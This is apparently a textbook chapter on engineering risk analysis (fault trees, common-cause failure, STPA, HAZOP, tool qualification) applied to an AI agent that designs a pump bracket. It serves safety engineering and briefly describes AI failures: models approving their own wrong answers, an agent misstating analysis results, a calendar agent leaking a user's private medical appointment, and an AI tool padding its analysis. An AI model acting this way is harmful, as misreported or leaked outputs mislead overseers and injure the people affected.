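A change of model affects some columns more than others. Severity depends on the pump and the walkway, so it stays the same. The detection rating still holds if an engineer or a fixed script does the checking, but not if the agent checks itself. The occurrence ratings lose their supporting evidence, and the list of failure modes needs review because a new model can fail in new ways. The manufacturer should therefore record the model version next to each occurrence rating. If it had rated the misstated result at 3 based on the old model's record, it would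 have to return the rating to 4 or higher until it had tested the new model, and the priority would go back from Low to High.

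## Calculating whether several checks are enough: probabilistic risk assessment

Failure mode and effects analysis covers one error at a time, so the bracket manufacturer cannot use it to work out how many flawed designs will get past two checks in a row. For that, it can use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts break a serious failure into smaller events, estimate a probability for each, and combine the probabilities according to how the events are connected. The method gained prominence in the Apollo space programme. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), its first large-scale application was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

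### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. For the bracket, the unwanted event is that the agent completes a dangerously flawed design. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent misreads the load in 2% of designs, models the supports wrongly in 5% and leaves out a load case in 2%. Any one of these errors is enough to cause the event, so an OR gate joins them.

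A fourth cause needs two events. The pump has to change late in the project (4% of designs), and the software has to miss that the old stress result is now outdated (25% of those cases). These events meet at an AND gate, which multiplies them: 0.04 × 0.25 = 1%. For independent causes, the OR gate gives

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The result is 9.7%, close to the plain sum of 10%. The sum is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the failure. This tree has four, and three of them contain only one error.

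An event tree runs forward from a starting event and branches wherever a safeguard works or fails. Here the starting event is a flawed design, and the safeguards are a hand calculation and an engineer's review, each of which misses 10% of flaws. Of 10,000 designs, 1,000 are flawed. The hand calculation catches 900 of them, and the review catches 90 of the remaining 100. The company releases the other ten flawed designs, or 0.1% of all designs.

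The two trees fit together in a bow-tie diagram. The flawed design is the knot in the middle, with its causes branching to the left and its possible consequences to the right. Each safeguard is drawn as a barrier across the path it blocks. A form with a field for the running speed is a barrier on the left, while the review and the pump's steel safety cable are barriers on the right. The diagram is useful even without probabilities, because a path with no barrier is easy to see.

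Analysts can also estimate whether the layers of protection are enough with layer of protection analysis, a simpler calculation from the chemical industry. An agent that designs 2,000 brackets a year produces 200 flawed ones, and two of these get past the two checks. If a shake test in the workshop misses 10% of the remaining flawed brackets and the cable fails once in 100 times, the pump falls 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years, assuming that every flawed bracket eventually breaks. A company that tolerates only one fall in 1,000 years would need another layer. An analyst may count a layer only if it works independently of the original error and of the other layers, so the agent's review of its own report would not count.

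### When checks fail for the same reason

The event tree assumes that the review misses 10% of the flaws that the hand calculation missed. That figure is too low if both checks tend to miss the same flaws. For example, an engineer who takes the load for the hand calculation from the agent's report, and then compares the calculation with the same report, may miss a wrong load twice. Such a common-cause failure can remove much of the benefit of a second check.

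The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for redundant equipment, divides each check's misses into two parts. A share β has a cause that defeats both checks, and the rest occur independently. If each check misses a share q of flaws, both miss a flaw with probability

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this gives 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0264. Since 10% of designs are flawed, about 0.26% of all designs are flawed and still get released.

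| Of 10,000 designs | Independent checks | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the hand calculation | 900 | 900 |
| Caught by the review | 90 | about 74 |
| Released with a flaw | 10 | about 26 |

Adding a third check of the same quality reduces the share of flawed releases only to 0.21% if the common cause defeats that check too, whereas three independent checks would reduce it to 0.01%. Keeping two checks but halving β to 0.1 gives 0.18%. The manufacturer could try to halve β by having the engineer take the load from the customer's specification instead of the agent's report.

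The model assumes that both checks have the same miss rate, that a common cause always defeats both, that all other misses are independent, and that β is the same for every kind of flaw. The last assumption is the weakest for the bracket, because the two checks may share few misses when the agent mistypes a number but all of them when the specification omits vibration.

The agent and a check can also fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes this for software with a formula based on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee:

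P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t).

Here b is the chance that the builder makes a flaw in a given job, t is the chance that the check misses it, and E is the average over all jobs. The covariance is positive when both chances are high in the same jobs. Suppose that nine bracket jobs in ten are routine, with b and t both at 5%, and one in ten is unusual, with both at 55%. Each averages 10%, so if they were independent, 1% of jobs would end in a missed flaw. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 3.3%. It is higher because the unusual jobs are harder for both the builder and the check, even though the check has not copied the builder's mistakes.

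Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which the check misses flaws the builder introduced by the rate at which it misses flaws from another source. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If a reviewing model misses 30 of 100 flaws made by the bracket agent but 10 of 100 planted by engineers, the ratio is 3.

### Shared errors in programs and language models

Programmers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each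 program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs.

Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. In one shared error, programmers testing whether three points lay on a straight line checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute this error to a weak grasp of geometry rather than to the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

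Supporters of the technique attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. Their experiment had tested one small problem, and they had concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that the method is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents. Using combinations of five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages, the agents wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points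 fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several suppliers' agents.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and voting easily removes a single outlier's errors. Voting cannot correct an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

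Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A manufacturer that replaces both its design model and its checking model with better ones may therefore have fewer errors overall but a larger share that both models miss.

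These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of β, which also depends on how often one model catches what the other misses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used a different measure, the correlation between forecasting errors. It averaged 0.77 among three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. None of this work concerns stress analysis, but it gives a company little reason to assume that two models' errors are independent just because the models have different names.

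### Using one model to check another

The weakest arrangement is for a model to check its own answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small open-weight models to judge answers to questions about medical images. When checking their own work, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers on average. In another test that hid who wrote each answer, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own.

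Even when the models solved the same question again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the original error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79% of the cases that were already wrong. They did better with a narrow question about the visual detail that separated two competing answers. This exposed 24% of the wrong answers they had accepted, but also made them reject 12% of the correct ones. For the bracket, "Which surfaces does the analysis hold fixed?" is probably a better question than "Is the analysis correct?", because an engineer or a script can compare the reply with the four bolts.

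A different model may find different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from Google did no better than Opus.

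Song's study is a preprint by a single author, who excluded one run because its records were of uncertain origin. Its absolute figures are still a useful warning, because the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors, whereas two checks miss 2.64% in the event tree with β = 0.2. If two checks missed 43% of flawed bracket designs, the manufacturer would release 4.3% of its designs with a flaw.

The second model's inputs also matter. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent's own tests can confirm its misunderstanding of a specification. A second agent may adopt the same misunderstanding if it reads the first one's work or explanations. The bracket's checking model should therefore receive the customer's specification and the CAD file, but not the agent's summary of the job. If possible, it should also get its material data from a different source. If both models look up the alloy's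 yield strength in the same faulty database, they will agree on the wrong value. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that anyone who sees only the reports cannot distinguish independent confirmation from copies of the same evidence.

A check that uses a different method is more independent than a second language model. Ghanem names fixed analysis programs and formal proofs, though only for the kinds of error they cover. A script that calculates the bracket's natural frequency does not share a language model's tendencies, but it still needs the pump's running speed, which the specification omits. A shake test with the real pump can be run without that figure.

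### Proposals to adapt the method to AI

Nuclear analysts can divide a plant into pumps, valves and cables with known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts, and its supplier can change it at any time. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore consider ordinary fault trees insufficient for general-purpose AI.

In their version, assessors review the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions it can take and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from the harms. They choose broad probability bands, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, instead of exact figures, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They then combine the estimates in a report card.

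This procedure is designed for harm to whole societies and would be excessive for a bracket. The objection to fault trees, that nobody can divide a language model into parts with failure rates, is also weaker for an engineering agent. The manufacturer can divide the workflow into reading the load, setting the supports and running the analysis, and test each step, as long as it repeats the tests when the model changes.

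Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to collect the open problems. One approach they compare uses Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each event depends on others. For the bracket, a network could replace the single β with separate miss rates for each kind of flaw, and a further rate for how often the review misses a flaw that the hand calculation has already missed. This would be more realistic, but someone has to supply all those rates, and experts find them hard to estimate well.

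Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate the risk that remains after safeguards have done their work. They follow one path of failure through a system and give it the score

R = F · Rᵢ · E · S · A / K.

F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ how easily it reaches the system, E how feasible it is to exploit, S the severity of the final harm, and A how far the damage spreads along the way. K measures the safeguards as the probability of catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them.

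The same ratio can be calculated for the bracket. Without checks, the company would release 10% of its designs with a flaw. With two independent checks it would release 0.1%, so K would be 100. With β = 0.2 it would release 0.264%, and K would fall to about 38. Karim and colleagues warn against multiplying the benefits of safeguards that overlap, which here would overstate K by a factor of about 2.6. They also count only safeguards on the path in question, so a hand calculation of static stress would not count as a safeguard against vibration.

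Karim and colleagues tried the method on two simulated cases, a warehouse robot and a banking agent. The robot scored 2,563,283 and the banking agent scored 966,412. These scores have no unit. They are also less precise than their six or seven digits suggest, because their inputs are assumed values that nobody has calibrated against real failures. Karim and colleagues intend the scores only for comparison and acknowledge that they have not fully modelled how the factors depend on each other.

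### The dispute over numbers

Long before language models, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Combining several versions of the software does not solve the problem, because no experiment can show that the versions fail independently at those rates. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, the 3/n rule would require three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one machine more than 300,000 years.

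The bracket manufacturer has a less demanding target, but it will still have little data. Suppose that both checks examine 200 designs with known flaws. Each misses 20, including six that both miss. If the true miss rates are 10%, the best estimate of β is 0.24, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.63. Across that interval, the company would release between 0.11% and 0.64% of all its designs with a flaw, which is roughly two to 13 brackets a year.

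Unknown failure modes can cause a much larger error. If the team overlooks the missing load case, as it could in an FMEA, its fault tree gives 8% of designs as flawed, and with β = 0.2 the event tree gives 0.21% of designs as released with flaws. If another 2% of designs lack a vibration analysis and neither check looks for one, the true figure is 2.2%, about ten times as high. Testing the two checks further on familiar flaws would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

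Supporters of quantification reply that companies have to compare risks and costs anyway, and that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* rightly calls for estimates tied to explicit scenarios. The bracket calculation supports them up to a point. Even at the most favourable end of the interval, about two flawed brackets a year get through, so the company needs a further safeguard whatever the value of β. The calculation also shows that β is worth measuring. With a miss rate of 10%, halving β helps more than adding a third check if β is above about 0.16, and less if it is below.

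The numbers are therefore better suited to comparing safeguards than to declaring a design safe. *The Role of Risk Modeling* examines five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, that all combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely a failure seems. The bracket manufacturer could require a second means of holding any running machine hung above a walkway. A cable would protect the person below from a falling pump even if the bracket broke for a reason missing from the tree.

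## Analysing instructions and feedback: systems-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen even though nothing breaks, so a list of component failures will miss them. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with a security device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The devices and the ferry worked as designed, but the ferry's movement caused the devices to disable all the rental cars on board, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived.

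Nancy Leveson of MIT developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. It treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who instructs whom and what feedback comes back, look for instructions that would be dangerous in some situation, and work out what could cause each one.

### Losses and hazards

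A loss is any outcome that the people concerned refuse to accept. For the pump bracket, the team might list three:

- **L1:** injury to a person
- **L2:** damage to the machine
- **L3:** late delivery

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when conditions outside the system are at their worst. The manufacturer controls which brackets it releases but not when people use the walkway, so the team assumes that someone is standing under the pump.

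- **H1:** A bracket in service cannot carry its running pump (L1, L2).
- **H2:** The workshop has a drawing that no current stress analysis covers (L1, L2).
- **H3:** The workshop has no usable drawing by the agreed date (L3).

"The agent forgets vibration" is a possible cause of H1, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of the first stage because a team that starts by naming the agent as a cause may overlook the form, the engineer and the project manager. They also advise against listing more than about seven to ten hazards.

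### Who instructs whom

The second stage produces the control structure, a drawing of everyone and everything that gives instructions. It can also be written as a table.

| Who | Instructions | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Sets the engineer's deadline; passes late customer changes to the agent | Number of drawings released |
| Engineer | Gives the agent the specification; signs its report; grants a standing approval for minor changes | The agent's report |
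| Agent | Builds the CAD model; sets loads and supports; starts the analysis; submits the drawing for release | Results and error messages from the programs |
| Release system | Sends the drawing to the workshop | Confirmation that the file arrived |

Nobody in this table learns how the bracket behaves once the pump is running. If brackets crack, the customer may order new ones without reporting the failure. The project manager sees how many drawings went out but not how many errors the engineer sent back, so a tighter deadline looks like an improvement. The manager and the engineer can both instruct the agent, so each may assume the other has dealt with a problem.

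Everyone in the structure acts on a picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. They describe a Tupolev aircraft that touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. Switches on the wheels did not register the landing, so the reverse thrust would not deploy. The pilots expected it to work as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft instead accelerated forward and hit a highway embankment.

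### Unsafe instructions

An instruction can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the bracket.

| How the instruction is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The engineer gives the agent no running speed for a part that carries a running machine | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The agent fixes the whole back face in the analysis of a bracket that four bolts hold | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The project manager sends the agent a new pump's hole pattern without the pump's mass | H1, H2 |
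| Wrong time or order | The release system sends the drawing to the workshop before anyone has repeated the analysis for a new pump | H2 |
| Too long or too briefly | The engineer's standing approval stays in force after the supplier has replaced the agent's language model | H1, H2 |

Each entry names the situation that makes the instruction dangerous, because the same instruction is usually harmless in other situations. The entry must describe the actual situation rather than what someone believes it to be, since the next stage covers mistaken beliefs. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. For example, an engineer's hand calculation may catch a wrong load, but the company still wants the agent to enter the right one.

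The control structure contains ten instructions, so the team has 40 combinations to consider. Some will have several entries and others will have none. For example, starting an analysis has no duration, so it cannot last too long.

### How unsafe instructions come about

Suppose the customer replaces the 20 kg pump with a 32 kg one that has different bolt holes. The deadline is close, so the project manager sends the new hole pattern straight to the agent. The agent moves the holes, which counts as a minor change, and submits the drawing under the engineer's standing approval. The release system finds a valid approval and sends the drawing to the workshop. If the new pump's centre of gravity is the same distance from the frame as the old one's, the peak stress has risen from 80 MPa to 128 MPa (80 × 32/20), above the limit of 120 MPa.

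The agent moved the holes correctly, and the release system applied its rule. The engineer had signed a correct report on the old pump and did not know about the new one. A failure table has no obvious row for this, because the danger comes from the combination of the manager's shortcut and the standing approval.

The engineer never gives the agent a running speed because of the gap in the specification form, and nobody corrects the omission because the feedback is missing. With STPA, the team still has to think of vibration, but even a team that has never heard of resonance can see that there is no feedback from the running pump. Reports from service or a shake test would provide this feedback for vibration and for other forgotten loads.

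Analysts also look for correct instructions that nobody carries out. For example, the engineer may withdraw a drawing after the workshop has copied the file to its milling machine.

With ordinary software, analysts can read the rule that produced an instruction. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), notes that its steps fit engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks. The same difficulty arises with a language model. The bracket team cannot trace why the agent fixed the whole back face, but it can check whether the agent had a drawing of the bolts.

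The analysis covers the deadline, the form and the agent's support condition together, so the team can trace a cause from management to machining without first classifying it as technical or organisational.

### Three constraints

Analysts turn each unsafe instruction into a constraint by stating what must happen instead. The following three can be enforced by software or access rights:

1. The agent must not submit a drawing until a fixed script has compared the part's natural frequency with the running speed stated by the customer, or the customer has stated that the part carries no running machine.
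2. The release system must refuse a drawing unless its stress analysis used the current revisions of both the drawing and the specification.
3. The agent must accept changes only through the specification, never as direct messages from the project manager.

The second constraint alone would not have prevented the accident with the heavier pump. The release system would have rejected the drawing because the holes had moved, but the agent would then have repeated the analysis with the old mass of 20 kg. Under the third constraint, the manager has to open the specification, which lists the pump's mass next to the hole pattern. A careless manager could still change only the holes, so the specification form should require a new mass whenever someone enters a different pump.

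### Enforcing rules on an agent's tools

A constraint written into an agent's instructions is unreliable because the language model may not follow it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that separate software check every tool call before it runs, and uses STPA to decide which rules that software should enforce.

One example is an office agent that can list calendar events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and every tool works correctly.

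Doshi and colleagues start by identifying the people affected and what they value. A leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late message is a loss because the other participants value prompt notice. They derive requirements from these losses, then rules precise enough for software to check. The rules fall into four groups, which would also suit the bracket agent.

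| Group | Calendar agent | Bracket agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Private data goes into an email | An outdated stress result goes into a release request |
| Required | An email to each participant follows every change | A new analysis follows every change to the specification |
| Allowed without asking | The first notice to each participant | A finer mesh |
| Only after confirmation | Private details that the user may want to share | A running speed that the agent has estimated |

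To apply such rules, the software has to know what kind of data it is handling. In information flow control, each piece of data carries a label, and the software blocks data with certain labels from reaching certain tools. This is difficult with language models, because once a tool's output has entered the model's input, it can influence everything the model writes afterwards. Labels may also be missing, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes them optional. Doshi and colleagues want to make them compulsory, with at least three labels stating what a tool can do, whether data is confidential, and whether an output has been verified.

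Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules. This shows that the rules are consistent and effective in a small model. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's tool calls, or measured how many dangerous combinations their version of STPA finds.

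For the bracket, such software could guarantee that the running speed came from the customer, provided the labels are correct, but not that the customer stated the right speed. Doshi and colleagues themselves say that agents may warrant very little autonomy in safety-critical settings, or may not belong there at all.

### An AI tool that analyses itself

Engineers have also begun to use language models to carry out STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software controls the structure of the analysis. For every instruction in the control structure, the software creates four slots, one for each way the instruction could be unsafe. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot silently skip one. Further checks reject vague constraints. For example, "The project manager must allow adequate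 time for review" would fail because nobody can test "adequate".

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. Dangerous situations included a report emailed with unresolved errors and a language model that changes unnoticed between runs. They arrived at 21 tool principles for the content of an analysis, such as not inventing standards and naming who is responsible for each constraint. Eight governing principles cover the surrounding process and require, for instance, a log of every call to the model, a record of its version, and a block on exporting reports that have failed the checks.

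The tool principles made the model's answers safer. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 without principles to 1.85 with the 21 tool principles, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect (1.05). Adding the eight governing principles made no measurable difference, but they concern logs and exports, which single answers do not involve.

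In another experiment, two Claude models analysed the tool and together arrived at 18 of the 21 tool principles and all eight governing principles. An older pair of OpenAI models arrived at 12 tool principles and three governing principles. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the principles follow from the tool's design and that a capable model can derive them. However, the models' instructions already contained all 29 principles, which weakens this evidence. More convincingly, the older pair still arrived at an average of 4.7 of the eight governing principles in runs where the instructions contained no principles.

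The tool also analysed an emergency brake for cars, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. The average number of unsafe instructions it listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. No independent safety engineer checked the lists for errors or omissions, so the longer list is not necessarily better. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it filled all 156 slots, including the 39 about duration. Leveson and Thomas apply the duration category only to instructions that last for some time. Sending a report does not, so some of these 39 entries are probably padding.

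### Comparison with HAZOP

Chemical engineers have used a related method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for more than fifty years. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) traces it to the design of a phenol plant in 1964 at the British company ICI, which tried out the full method in 1968. The international standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC, 2016), describes sessions in which specialists from several fields go through a design part by part under a study leader. They use guide words to imagine how each part could deviate from what its designers intended.

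For the step "apply the pump's load to the bracket", the guide words might prompt these questions:

- **More:** What if the customer fits a heavier pump?
- **Less:** What if the agent enters too small a load?
- **Reverse:** What if the shock throws the pump upwards?
- **As well as:** What acts on the bracket in addition to the weight?

The last question could lead directly to considering vibration. Crawley reports a similar case on the Clyde oil platform, where the prompt "as well as" helped a team discover that a device for diverting gas from the well would erode at its bends.

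HAZOP is probably quicker than STPA for the agent's technical steps, because the team can apply the guide words directly to loads, supports and dimensions. It is less suited to finding the project manager's shortcut, because it does not cover who may instruct whom. However, engineers also apply HAZOP to written procedures, and Crawley describes one study that found the original procedure to be dangerous. The bracket manufacturer could use HAZOP for the analysis steps and STPA for approvals and late changes.

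### Effort, skill and likelihood

Supporters of STPA disagree about how much work it takes. Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and more, at much lower cost. However, they are promoting their own method, and some of the comparisons come from MIT's workshops on it. Tetteh and colleagues also favour STPA but call it tedious and see its cost as the main obstacle. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, allows about 40 hours for hands-on training and describes the analysis in a tutorial of under 5.5 hours as superficial. A team of five would therefore spend about 200 working hours on training before its first real analysis. That time is easier to justify for a workflow that will produce thousands of parts than for a single bracket.

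The result also depends on who draws the control structure. If the bracket team leaves out the manager's messages to the agent, because officially there are none, it will miss the accident with the heavier pump. Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories of unsafe instruction are provably complete, but a team can still miss entries within them. HAZOP also depends on the people doing it. Crawley considers the study leader more important to its success than the training of the other members, and warns that a tired team can stop contributing within minutes. In either method, the team should include someone who knows how people really work when a deadline is close.

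The most practical objection to STPA is that it does not rank its findings by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas intend this, arguing that probabilities suit parts that fail at random, which software and people do not. Their argument is weaker for AI agents, which can give different answers to the same task. Rodrigues and colleagues measured how often CAD agents fail silently. But testing the agent cannot measure how often managers take shortcuts.

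Leveson and Thomas allow teams to rank findings by the losses they lead to. This hardly helps with the bracket, because every entry in the table of unsafe instructions can lead to an injury. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written at the Finnish research centre VTT, adds optional extensions and includes the risk priority number among its topics. Such scores, like the risk matrix adapted for electric air taxis, reintroduce the difficulties of the older methods.

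The manufacturer could instead begin with the constraints that are easiest to enforce. Comparing the revision numbers of a drawing, a specification and a stress analysis takes a few lines of code, so the manufacturer can add that check without first estimating how often the numbers will differ.

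## Qualifying the agent as a software tool: aviation and automotive rules

The script that compares revision numbers and the agent whose work it checks are both software tools. Aviation and the car industry assess such tools because a faulty one can insert an error into a product or fail to detect an existing error. For example, a compiler might turn correct source code into faulty machine code, or a test program might report that the tests covered code they never ran.

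Tool qualification is the formal process of showing that developers can rely on a software tool in safety-critical work. *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from the test software vendor LDRA, quotes the aim of the aviation rules, which is that a qualified tool should give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes it eliminates, reduces or automates. The tool therefore has to match the work it replaces, which may be far from perfect. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) adds that the committee behind the rules wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at certain kinds of analysis.

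### Five qualification levels in aviation

Aviation authorities accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that an aircraft's software meets their safety rules. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify software tools. According to Rapita Systems, another supplier of test software, a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool's output to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying that output. Three criteria describe the possible effects of an error in the tool.

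- **Criterion 1:** The output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A program that generates code from a design is an example.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool could fail to detect an error, and the company also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other checks.
- **Criterion 3:** The tool could fail to detect an error, but the company relies on it only for the check it performs. A program that compares source code with a coding standard is an example.

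The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on both the criterion and the software level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. TQL-1 is the strictest.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

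Rapita publishes this table, and the same levels appear in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A company might use a program to check that a piece of code can never divide by zero. Criterion 3 applies if the result only replaces a manual review for that error, but the stricter criterion 2 applies if the company also drops some later tests. Pothon explains that criterion 2 is stricter because DO-178C requires several checks in a row and the company is removing one of them.

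The levels differ in how much a company must know about the tool. For TQL-4, the documents must describe every function of the tool and give details of its architecture, and someone must verify that the tool matches them. At TQL-1, the work approaches what DO-178C requires for the most critical airborne software. The tool's user also has duties, such as documenting what the tool is needed for and testing it in the environment where it will run.

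The aviation scheme covers software tools and does not regulate mechanical design itself. Rapita notes that companies can also apply DO-330 to tools for designing systems or hardware, but Pothon points out that each field must first define its own criteria and levels. Nobody has done this for agents that design brackets, so any level given to the bracket agent is assigned by analogy.

### Three confidence levels in the car industry

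Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets out the standard's rules for tools. Assessors first rate the tool's impact as TI1 if a malfunction could neither insert an error into the safety-related product nor leave one undetected, and as TI2 otherwise. They then rate their confidence that the development process would prevent or detect a malfunction as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything lower). The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL).

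| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools at TCL1 need no qualification, but those at TCL2 and TCL3 do, as Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* and Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* both explain. Siemens, which sells design tools to chip makers, warns against advertisements claiming that a tool has "achieved" TCL2. The level depends on how a company uses the tool, so the same agent could be at TCL1 in one design office and TCL3 in another.

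A company can qualify a tool in four ways. It can rely on experience from earlier use, evaluate how the supplier developed the tool, validate it with tests, or use a tool that the supplier developed under a safety standard. The methods the standard recommends depend on the confidence level and on the ASIL, the integrity level derived from the hazard in the car.

The two schemes treat partial checks differently. In aviation, fully verifying the output removes the need to qualify the tool, but a check that catches most but not all errors does not lower the required level. In the car industry, a medium-quality check can lower a tool from TCL3 to TCL2, and a good one can lower it to TCL1.

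Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262 – Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, used this flexibility on 37 tools for developing automotive software. For each use of a tool, they listed what could go wrong and which existing steps would prevent or reveal it. Eleven tools were at TCL2 or TCL3. The developers then added checks, most of which took little effort, such as reading a log file to see whether the compiler had run with the right settings. Ten of the 11 moved to TCL1, so only one still needed qualification. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Most of the team worked for Validas, which developed the software used for the analysis, so an independent estimate of the savings would be useful.

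### The bracket agent under both schemes

If the pump fell, it could kill someone on the walkway. In aviation, a failure that could kill a small number of people corresponds roughly to software level B. The following table assumes level B and compares the agent's functions with no checking and with full independent checking of every output.

| Function | Aviation, unchecked | Cars, unchecked | Fully checked |
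|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the CAD model and drawing | Criterion 1, TQL-2 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | No aviation qualification; TCL1 |
| Runs the stress analysis | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | No aviation qualification; TCL1 |
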